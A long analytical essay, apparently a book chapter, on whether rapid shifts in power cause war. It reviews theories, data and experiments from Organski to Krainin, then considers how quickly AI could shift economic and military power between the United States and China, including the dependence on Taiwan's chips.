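Luck is hard to rule out with so few cases. If the Anglo-American disputes, the atomic monopoly, China's bomb and the Soviet decline had each carried a 20% risk of war between great powers, the chance of avoiding war in all four would still have been 41%. At 50% each, it would have been only 6%. Four peaceful outcomes are therefore some evidence against very high risks but very little against moderate ones. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians distrust the general lessons that policymakers want from nuclear history.

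Other evidence suggests that the nuclear risks were real. In October 1962 the Soviet Union was secretly installing missiles in Cuba that would have sharply increased the number of warheads it could land on American cities. Several of Kennedy's advisers made the usual argument for preventive war, that the United States should bomb the missiles before they were ready. They did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Kennedy instead blockaded Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

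Soviet decline also brought a war scare in the early 1980s. The KGB used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power, and its analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60% of the American level and dangerously inferior at 40%. According to an American intelligence review completed in 1990, the model's result had dropped to 45% by 1984. Soviet agents abroad meanwhile looked for signs of an American surprise attack, such as lights on late in government offices. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system misidentified sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm because he doubted that anyone would start a war with so few.

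## What models, statistics and experiments say about speed

A handful of peaceful and violent cases cannot show how much the speed of a shift adds to the risk of war. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied the question by counting wars across many pairs of states, building formal models and, more recently, having students play bargaining games for money. Some found that fast shifts are more dangerous, and others found no effect. One argument holds that it is safer for one state to overtake another quickly than slowly.

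### Organski and the danger of catching up

A.F.K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that an even balance of power makes war more likely. Statesmen had long assumed that it keeps the peace, because neither side can be confident of winning. In Organski's account, which became known as power transition theory, the strongest state arranges international rules to suit itself and is too strong for anyone to challenge. The danger comes when a dissatisfied rising state catches up and can hope to change the rules by force. Organski thought a rapid rise was especially dangerous because it gave neither side time to adjust.

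Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using gross national product to measure power. They paired the leading states in successive periods from 1860 on. In the version of their table that runs to 1980, ten cases involved one state overtaking another of roughly equal power. Five of these led to war, while none of the other ten cases did.

If the five wars had been spread at random across the twenty cases, all of them would have fallen among the overtakings less than 2% of the time. But several pairs fought each other in the same world war, so the five wars are not independent. If they amounted to three independent wars, chance alone would produce the same pattern about one time in ten. Half of the overtakings ended peacefully, and the table did not separate fast overtakings from slow ones.

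### Why growth may not matter

*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow, 1992) models a rising state that chooses when to challenge the existing division of benefits and a declining state that chooses whether to resist. War breaks out only if the rising state challenges and the declining state resists. If the declining state submits, it must from then on accept whatever terms a war would have brought at each moment, and those terms keep getting worse.

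*War and Power*, a university lecture, works through a version of the model. Time t runs from −1 to 1, and the two states are equal in power at t = 0. Let γ (gamma) stand for how quickly the rising state gains, and C for what a war costs the declining state. If that state is neutral towards risk, it resists as long as

γ(1 − t)²/12 > C.

The left side is what the declining state saves by fixing the outcome now instead of accepting worse terms until the end of the transition. It is larger when the rival grows faster, so a state in rapid decline keeps resisting until later. But the rising state also gains more by waiting when it grows quickly, since it will soon get better terms without a fight.

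This example uses invented numbers to compare the two effects. The rising state holds 35% of a disputed territory. The damage from war would be 0.02 for each side, where 1 is the value of holding the whole territory for half of the transition.

| Rising state's growth (γ) | Declining state resists until | Most the rising state can gain by fighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | t = 0.02 | 0.029 | War |
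| 0.50 | t = 0.31 | 0.002 | War |
| 0.90 | t = 0.48 | −0.005 | Peace |

In this case faster growth leads to peace, because the rising state decides to wait. The existing division of the territory matters more than growth. If the rising state held only 20%, it would fight at all three growth rates, and if it held 45%, it would not fight at any.

Kim and Morrow then examined wars between great powers and found that the rising state's growth rate had no effect on the chance of war. In their account, war becomes more likely when both sides expect it to do them little harm, when the rising state is dissatisfied with what it has, and when it is willing to take risks. They also thought a declining state that dislikes risk would resist for longer. That last result depends on the form chosen for the declining state's preferences. *War and Power* uses a different but equally reasonable form and reaches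 the opposite result. The effect of growth on how long the declining state resists is the same in both forms.

Kim and Morrow also doubted that power transitions directly cause the largest wars, because they thought no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. Moltke is evidence against this reasoning, since he pressed for a war that he expected to be ruinous. Kim and Morrow argued that transitions cause small wars, which sometimes grow when other powers join in, as Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia did in 1914. Allies can therefore spread the fighting as well as add to each side's strength.

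### When the trend bends

According to Charles Doran's power cycle theory, the danger comes from changes in how fast a state's share of world power rises or falls. Over a long period, that share usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again until it peaks and declines. The speed can change even if every state's growth rate stays constant. Suppose two states hold all the world's power, and one grows three percentage points a year faster than the other. The faster-growing state gains about 0.27 percentage points of share a year when it holds 10% of the total, and 0.75 when it holds 50%. At 80% it gains only 0.48, because its rival has less share left to lose.

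Governments tend to project the recent trend forward in a straight line. This works for decades and then fails at what Doran calls critical points, where growth in a state's share of power starts to slow, where the share peaks, where its decline starts to slow, and where it bottoms out. Doran's *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* argues that leaders who discover the error become anxious and more willing to use force. The further ahead they have planned, the larger their error. By this reasoning, a fast rise that everyone has correctly projected may be quite safe, while a small bend in a slow trend may be dangerous. Doran and Wes Parsons reported in 1980 that great powers were more likely to start large wars near critical points than at other times.

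Doran's best example is Germany, whose share of power peaked about ten years before 1914 while its output was still growing strongly. This helps explain how Hugo Stinnes could expect Germany to dominate Europe's economy while Bethmann Hollweg thought the future belonged to Russia. But Doran counts nine critical points among the great powers in the twenty years after 1885, so a war at nearly any date would have followed soon after one of them. Leaders also cannot see a critical point when it comes, as Doran accepts, so a historian has to show separately that they noticed the change. German leaders in July 1914 talked about Russian railways and army corps, which were much easier to count than shares of world power.

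### Slow shifts and delayed wars

Powell's condition for preventive war compares the cost of fighting with the shift in power in a single period, so slow economic growth seems unlikely to cause war. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) allows the shift to continue over any number of periods. A declining state then compares a war now with everything it will lose later, so many small losses can lead to war just as one large loss can. This connects the commitment problem with the long economic changes that Organski studied.

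In the earlier worked example, very patient governments might fight over a shift that took as long as 52 years. But they would have to be confident that the rivalry would last that long. If each year there were a 5% chance of it ending on terms as good for the declining state as the result of a war now, the limit would drop to eight years. Slow shifts are therefore dangerous in this model mainly when leaders expect permanent hostility. Hostility can end during a slow shift, and China was no longer America's enemy by the time it had the missiles that Rowen forecast.

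Krainin also shows that a shift may cause war only after a delay. If everyone knows that a rival's chance of winning will stay at 30% for ten years and then jump to 70%, the declining state waits and attacks just before the jump. It can attack on the same terms then as now, and it enjoys the benefits of peace in the meantime. Anyone looking for a change in power during the years before the war would find none.

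### Hidden weapons programmes

All of these models treat economic growth as outside a state's control. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), agree that such growth could shift power enough, and quickly enough, to start a preventive war, but they consider such shifts rare. Most large, rapid shifts come from building weapons, which a government can choose not to do.

A state will not start a dangerous weapons programme if its rivals can see everything it does, because they would attack before it finished, and so peace holds. The danger comes from secrecy, because a state that thinks it can hide a programme may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals find out, and a rival that fears this may attack on suspicion alone.

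This means that the better preventive attacks work, the more often they hit states that are not building a weapon. Suppose the stronger state would lose 10 units by attacking and 100 if a rival finished a weapon. It does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 10%. If it attacked at exactly that level of suspicion, nine out of ten of its targets would be innocent. If it would lose 50 units by attacking, it would wait until the chance was 50%, and half of its targets would be innocent.

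Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept poor records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. Saddam Hussein also had reasons not to look defenceless, especially to Iran. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials thought a mistake about Iraq could be far more harmful than before, and many of them expected a short and fairly cheap war. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active nuclear programme, but this did not prove that none existed, and the United States attacked a country whose power was not rising.

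The theory fits nuclear programmes in weak states better than rivalries between great powers. Russia's army programme of 1913–1914 was large, fast and no secret, yet the risk of a German attack did not deter Russia from starting it. Attacking a great power brings heavy losses, so the threat to do so may become credible only in a crisis. When an attacker would suffer few losses, however, speed matters mainly because a shorter programme gives outsiders less time to discover it.

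### Counting wars across many pairs of states

Great-power wars are rare, and one way to get more cases is to include smaller states. Fogg (2009), in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used more than 571,000 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year between 1821 and 2001. Fogg measured how fast the gap in power between the two states had changed over the previous five years, and gave more weight to pairs that were powerful or near each other. War was more likely when the gap had changed faster. The rising, dissatisfied state usually did not provoke the fighting.

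This is one of the most direct tests of speed, but it has two serious weaknesses. It counts every use of force as a war, so a border skirmish has the same weight as the German invasion of Russia. It also measures power with the Composite Index of National Capabilities, which averages a state's shares of the world's iron and steel, energy, population, urban population, soldiers and military spending. A small state with equal shares of all six would raise its score by about a third if it doubled its army and military budget. Governments do this when they expect to fight, so some of the fast shifts may be results of an expected war rather than causes of it.

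Another problem with measuring past change is that the motive for preventive war depends on what leaders expect. Levy argued in 1987 that this motive grows with how fast a state expects to decline, but also with how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and its chance of winning now with acceptable losses. Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) built a statistical forecast of each state's future power to stand in for these expectations. When a state's forecast chance of winning a future war against another state rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it.

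This is better evidence for the preventive motive than a count of cases where one state overtook another, because the forecast comes before the war. But the forecast measures the size of an expected shift rather than its speed, so a large, slow shift could produce the same result as a small, fast one. A statistical forecast may also differ from what leaders believed at the time.

### States that cut back

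Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) examines 16 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost ground. Most of the states retrenched, generally promptly, by cutting military spending, giving up commitments or relying more on allies. The deeper the decline, the more they retrenched. Since MacDonald and Parent measure depth by what a state loses over only a few years, a deep decline in their data is also a fast one. Their findings therefore go against the idea that governments react to rapid decline with aggression.

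Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline*, a review of the book, adds that other states seldom attacked the declining powers, which tended to win the conflicts they started. But Britain is the declining state in six of the 16 cases, and Germany is the rising one in eight. The results may partly reflect Britain's skill at making concessions and its position as an island with an empire it could cut back, whereas Austria-Hungary in 1914 had no distant commitments to give up.

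The political scientist Graham Allison also studied 16 cases, going back five centuries, and counted war in 12 of them. War was much more common in his cases than in MacDonald and Parent's, largely because the two lists contain different kinds of case. Allison chose cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, though critics say that several were not real transitions. MacDonald and Parent chose cases in which a state fell in the economic rankings, which often happens without a rivalry serious enough to cause war.

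In *Lost in transition* (2009), Lebow and Valentino reject most of power transition theory. They found that real power transitions are very rare, seldom result from different rates of economic growth, and have mostly been peaceful. Wars have more often caused transitions than resulted from them. In 1945, for example, Germany and Japan ceased to be great powers because they had lost a war, and Britain fell far behind the Soviet Union and the United States partly because of what it had spent to win. If a table records only that a war and a change of rank occurred in the same twenty years, a reader could easily mistake the effect for the cause. Doran disagrees about the First World War, since British power had been declining for decades before it and German power had already peaked.

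### Bargaining games in the laboratory

An experiment avoids reverse causation because the researcher sets the shift in power. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, recruited 470 students in Nanjing across seven versions of a bargaining game. Each session had 20 rounds of two stages. In each stage, a "rising" player offered a "declining" player part of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepted or fought. Fighting ended the round, and the winner took all 20 tokens, but both players paid for the fight. Only the declining player could start a fight, so that player did not have to fear being attacked.

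In the basic version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second, and fighting cost each player 5 tokens. An immediate fight was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so purely self-interested players should always have fought. In another version, the chance fell from 70% to 30%, so an immediate fight was worth only 9 tokens and a generous first offer should have prevented it.

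| Version of the game | Prediction | First-stage fights |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, chance falls from 80% to 30% | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift, from 70% to 30% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages first | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner and role in all rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

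Larger shifts led to more fighting, as the theory predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. It was clearest when the rising player offered all 10 tokens at the start: declining players fought 46.8% of the time after the larger shift and 25.1% after the smaller one. Changing the cost of fighting had a bigger effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the first offer was the maximum, fights broke out only 7.8% of the time.

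Letting players talk freely cut fighting by about half, even though no message was binding. Many of the pairs who talked agreed on an equal split. Binding promises did less than expected because rising players often promised too little. In 42.2% of cases they promised less than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from a fight. Some declining players also rejected offers worth more than a fight, apparently because they thought the offers were unfair.

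The comparison between the larger and smaller shifts is flawed because Abbink and colleagues made the shift smaller by lowering the declining player's initial chance of winning, which also made an immediate fight less attractive. Students may have fought less because their present odds were worse, whatever they thought about the future. The game also has only one step from strong to weak, so it cannot vary the speed of the shift. A direct test of speed would keep the total shift the same and spread it over two, five or ten stages.

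In an earlier experiment that Dustin Tingley published in 2011, preventive wars became more common when the future counted for more. This supports the models' prediction that patient governments are more likely to start them. The stakes in both experiments were far lower than in a real war, and the students in Nanjing earned only about ten dollars each.

### Could a faster overtaking be safer?

If two states are most likely to fight while they are about equally powerful, war may be less likely when one overtakes the other quickly, because they spend less time in that period. William Reed argued in 2003 that evenly matched states are the most likely to misjudge each other. Fogg cites a 1997 study by Carole Alsharabati that concluded slow transitions are riskier because they leave more time for a chance incident to start a war.

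The strength of this argument depends on whether a faster shift also raises the annual risk of war. Suppose two states count as roughly equal when the rising one has 80% to 120% of the leader's power. The table covers two cases, one where the risk of war is 1% in every year of rough equality and one where that annual risk rises in proportion to the growth gap.

| Growth gap, percentage points a year | Years of rough equality | Total risk of war at 1% a year | Total risk if yearly risk equals the growth gap |
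|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 14 | 13% | 34% |
| 6 | 7 | 7% | 34% |

If the yearly risk is constant, the fastest overtaking is about five times safer than the slowest because it ends sooner. If the yearly risk rises in proportion to speed, this advantage disappears, and if it rises more steeply, fast transitions are more dangerous than slow ones. Fogg expected the shorter time at risk and the higher yearly risk to work against each other, and found that the higher yearly risk had the stronger effect, though the weaknesses of that data apply here too.

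Britain and the United States show how hard it is to identify the dangerous years. In Bairoch's estimates, American manufacturing output rose from 80% to 120% of Britain's between roughly 1886 and 1898. The two countries were therefore close to equal in manufacturing during the Venezuelan crisis of 1895, but the Royal Navy was still far stronger than the American one, and naval strength would have mattered most in a war at sea.

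The commitment problem also makes the danger greatest before the two states are equal, because a declining state that wants a preventive war should attack while it still has a clear advantage. A faster shift shortens that period too, but leaves less time to negotiate a settlement or build defences. Speed clearly protects the rising state only if the shift is over before its rival can notice it, decide on war and prepare. The rising state would then be strong enough to make its own demands, as Britain was against China.

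### Why the results conflict

Great-power wars are so rare that even a large effect of speed would be hard to detect. Suppose fast shifts led to war 40% of the time and slow ones 20%. A researcher would need about 80 independent cases of each kind to have a good chance of finding that difference. *The War Ledger* had 20 cases in all, and *Twilight of the Titans* had 16. So when Kim and Morrow found no effect of growth, they could rule out only a fairly large one. Other studies have hundreds of thousands of observations, but most of these add little evidence because they are pairs of countries that would never have fought, or the same pair counted again a year later.

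Researchers also measure power differently. Organski and Kugler used gross national product, while Fogg used an index that gives heavy weight to steel production and troop numbers, so two researchers may disagree about whether a transition happened.

The studies also use "speed" to mean different things. Kim and Morrow's γ measures how far power shifts during a transition of fixed length. Fogg used the change over the previous five years, Bell and Johnson used an expected change, and the students in Nanjing faced a single drop. Bell and Johnson found that war was more likely when a large shift was expected, which could be true even if the growth rate by itself had no effect. The evidence that leaders react to large expected losses is therefore stronger than the evidence that they react to speed itself.

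Fast economic shifts between great powers have been rare. American manufacturing gained on British manufacturing by a little over 3% a year, which was unusually fast. The growth gaps that worried Britain before 1914 and the Soviet Union in the 1980s were only about one percentage point. Statistical patterns drawn from gaps of this size can't show what would happen if one country outgrew another by 20 points a year.

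## How fast AI could move economic and military power

The American economy still grows by roughly 2% a year and China's by about 5% on official figures. AI has not yet produced a growth gap of 20 points a year between large countries. Forecasts of a sudden AI-driven power shift start from the pace of AI progress, which is much faster than economic growth.

AI could improve quickly without quickly shifting power between countries. Companies and armies may take years to put a better model to use. Engineers, for example, had been improving steam engines for seventy years before a steam-powered British warship got past the defences of Canton. And if every country adopts a better model at the same time, the balance of power between them stays the same.

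### How fast the models improve

METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks a model can finish. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could finish tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the length doubled about every five months. The figure for Claude is the least certain because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's range for it is 5 to 66 hours.

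Scores on other tests have also been rising faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models brought a one-time jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

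In 2026 AI may have begun to speed up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks that autumn studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and found that those models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as two years of progress in one. METR judges that the figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

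The same month, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported a different measure, its models' average error when predicting the next piece of text in material they have not seen. The models first learn by making such predictions on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The error, a logarithm, fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving famous open problems in mathematics. If it is a natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece a typical probability of 37%, and the later model gave it 47%. OpenAI's plot shows the decline accelerating steeply in 2026.

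These small changes in error accompanied very large changes in what the models could do, but the two are only loosely related. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from training done after pretraining.

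OpenAI also gives AI less credit than METR does. It attributes most of the steep fall in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI made real contributions to designing the newest models. Both accounts may be right. METR relied on benchmark scores, which reflect every stage of training, and warned that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement.

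Results from everyday research are less impressive than benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents (models that carry out many steps of a job on their own) rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the gain may reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

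Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that benchmark trends badly overestimate what AI can do at work, and that the error is growing. In February, a model finished 12-hour tasks about half the time in METR's tests, but eight months later OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of much shorter jobs. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, which is often not true of a researcher's work. But the success rate on real tasks doubled in seven months, so the criticism applies more to estimates of how capable AI is now than to the claim that it is improving quickly.

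### How fast people put them to use

AI companies are the fastest adopters of their own products. In June 2026, agents at OpenAI did less total work than its human researchers. By August, they did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People still set the priorities and judged the results.

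AI use is still limited in most of the economy. Fortune reported in December 2026, citing Census Bureau figures, that a quarter of American businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's third-quarter survey, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. McKinsey found in August that 37% of companies saw any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The profit figure matters most for national power, because a company that buys AI but earns no more from it adds little to what its government can tax.

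Armed forces vary just as much in how quickly they put new technology to use, and war shortens the delay. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Ukraine, fighting for survival, went from making a few thousand small drones in 2022 to about two million in 2024, though people piloted nearly all of them.

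Some military uses of AI don't need wide adoption. OpenAI says its latest models have transformative abilities in cybersecurity, and a government could use a few thousand agents to attack a rival's networks even if its own factories worked much as before. Similarly, British steamers reached the Grand Canal while China's economy was still larger than Britain's.

### The American lead over China

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees complained that American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash were building on these models because they were cheap and good.

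This comparison covers only publicly available models. The models that METR connected with Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so the American lead may be larger than it appears. If Chinese laboratories also keep their best work private, nobody can say how much larger it is.

The United States has a much bigger advantage in chips and money. In a 2025 sample of the world's large AI clusters by Epoch AI, it had about three-quarters of the computing power and China had about 15%. American export controls stop China from buying the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres. Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, had promised 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years.

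China is ahead of the United States in most of what AI would need to make physical goods. It generates more than twice as much electricity and accounts for nearly 30% of world manufacturing, against about 17% for the United States. In 2024 its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. The United States has the advantage if AI mainly produces software and research in the next few years, but China starts from a better position if AI mainly produces robots and the goods they make.

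### A country that outgrows the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed argument for an extreme power shift, though he calls it speculative. His paper for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), examines whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, through economic growth alone. He deliberately leaves out how other countries might respond militarily.

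The argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, and on robots for manual work. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With both technologies, it could spend that output on more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output to spend. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger.

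Davidson describes this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

Here Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The equation follows from assuming the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Output would become infinite after 1/(kY₀) years, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe a period before energy, materials or something else runs short.

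The table follows two invented countries. One starts with an output of 100 and grows at 4% a year, and the other starts with 50 and grows at 2%.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio between them | Ratio if both grew 3% every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 167 | 63 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 500 | 83 | 6 | 2 |
| 24 | 2,500 | 96 | 26 | 2 |

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, a two-to-one lead stays two to one. Under Davidson's equation, the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, but 25 years behind. At the start, that lag means it is half the larger one's size. By year 24, the larger economy doubles in about six months, so the same lag leaves the smaller one with only a small fraction of the larger one's output.

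All of this depends on growth accelerating, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed it up much. He also considers several objections that apply even if growth does accelerate.

Countries that trade grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies already have slightly more than that. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so they would lose their majority if any member left.

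He also thinks the United States alone could produce more than half of world output. He compares it with Britain, whose share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce 73% of the total.

The comparison shows that one country's share can change enormously, but it is a poor guide to how fast. Britain's eightfold rise took four centuries in these figures. British manufacturing grew faster in Bairoch's estimates, roughly thirteenfold relative to the rest of the world between 1750 and 1860, but that is still only a little over 2% a year. To repeat the eightfold rise in a decade, the United States would have to outgrow everyone else by about 23% a year. Britain also never produced close to half of world output, and it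 lost ground once Germany and the United States learned to use the same machines.

No country can make everything that growth requires. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an American attempt to replace it would start years behind. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had produced more than half of world output beforehand, it would still do so afterwards, and could then outgrow the others. It might also threaten to end trade to get favourable terms, or separate its economy gradually.

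This argument depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If the United States had 60% of world output and fell to a third of its former level while the rest of the world fell only to half, the two sides would end up equal. The sacrifice also makes sense only if growth is already very fast. An economy that doubles every year recovers from a fall to a third of its size in about 19 months, but one that grows by 3% a year needs 37 years.

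**Diffusion.** Davidson takes most seriously the objection that the leader has to discover each new technology, while other countries can copy it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Copying AI may be even easier. OpenAI helped others build reasoning models just by announcing its first one. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

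The leading country's own businesses would spread the technology too. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German engineers how to make better robots, which would then be built and kept in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid profitable sales and accept a smaller American economy in return for a larger share of the world economy. Davidson thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort, most plausibly by an American-led bloc that extended current chip controls to AGI.

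How much diffusion helps depends on how fast the leader is growing. A rival seven months behind would produce two-thirds as much as the leader if output doubled every year, but less than 1% as much if it doubled every month. People who expect the faster growth argue that engineers working at human speed could never copy products quickly enough. Davidson replies that the followers would have capable AI of their own, and that copying a machine should be easier than inventing it. Who is right depends on whether the leader could keep everyone else's AI far behind its own for long enough. There has been little evidence since 2023 that it could, though growth in that period was much slower.

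Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it blocked the diffusion of its technology, but that it may well fail to block it. He adds that such a lead might become permanent if the country claimed most of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

### Why a lead in invention may not be enough

When a new technology spreads from a country's laboratories to its ordinary businesses, it helps that country pull ahead by turning an invention into wealth, while its spread to other countries lets them catch up. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the spread of technology within countries has decided which states rose. He looks at technologies that many industries can use, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, and at which country had enough ordinary engineers to spread them.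 Many other accounts of the industrial revolutions credit the country that invented the new products and dominated the new industries.

Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914 and developed a process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. But it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. But American companies made wider use of computers, and the United States stayed ahead. On Ding's view, the first country to build AGI could still lose to one that uses slightly worse AI in many more workplaces.

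New technology spreads slowly through an economy. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half in 1919. Much of the benefit came only after owners had rebuilt their plants, because a factory laid out around one big steam engine gained little from replacing it with one big motor.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them, and they expect the economic effects to take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations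 change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they see a wide and growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

The surveys of 2026 mostly support them, as does the contrast between AI's results on benchmarks and its results in OpenAI's own research. It is less clear whether AI will remove the shortage that Ding emphasises. Factory owners in 1900 needed people to redesign their buildings for electric motors, whereas a company can ask an AI agent to rewrite its old software. OpenAI's researchers went from using agents a little to depending on them within months, but they work almost entirely on computers, and their employer wants them to change. Hospitals and steelworks may change more slowly because they have regulators, unions, liability and equipment bought to last thirty years.

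A slow spread would still shift power, as Britain's did, but other governments would have time to respond. The greatest uncertainty is in narrow fields such as cyberattack and weapons design, where a state may gain an advantage before the rest of its economy has changed.

### Taiwan's chips

The American lead in AI depends on Taiwan, which the United States does not control. Taiwan makes around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced logic chips, and nearly all of them come from one company, TSMC, which manufactures the AI chips that Nvidia and others design. Taiwan supplies the American AI industry with chips much as the province of Africa supplied Rome with grain.

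Unlike grain, chips keep working for years. If supplies from Taiwan stopped, existing data centres would keep running, but companies could no longer expand them. If the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise have tripled in a year, a year without deliveries would leave companies with a third of the computing power they had planned on. This would narrow the American lead over China, which would lose less because export controls have already forced it to rely more on its own, less advanced factories.

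TSMC is moving some production to Arizona. In March 2025 it raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, enough for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. It has said about 30% of its capacity for the most advanced chips will eventually be there. If TSMC's total output stayed the same, Taiwan's share of the world's best chips would fall from about 90% to about 63%. Losing the island would then cause a severe shortage of these chips instead of an almost complete one.

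Moving advanced chip production from Taiwan to the United States will take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, and volume production began in late 2024 with chips a generation behind its best. When the factory started making wafers for Nvidia's leading AI chips in 2025, TSMC still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. In early 2026 the American commerce secretary spoke of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier called that impossible because the suppliers and engineers had taken decades to gather in Taiwan.

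Many Taiwanese doubt that moving chip production to the United States would be wise. They call their chip industry a "silicon shield" because countries that need its chips have a reason to protect Taiwan. As the chip plants in Arizona grow, the United States will have less to lose if Taiwan falls.

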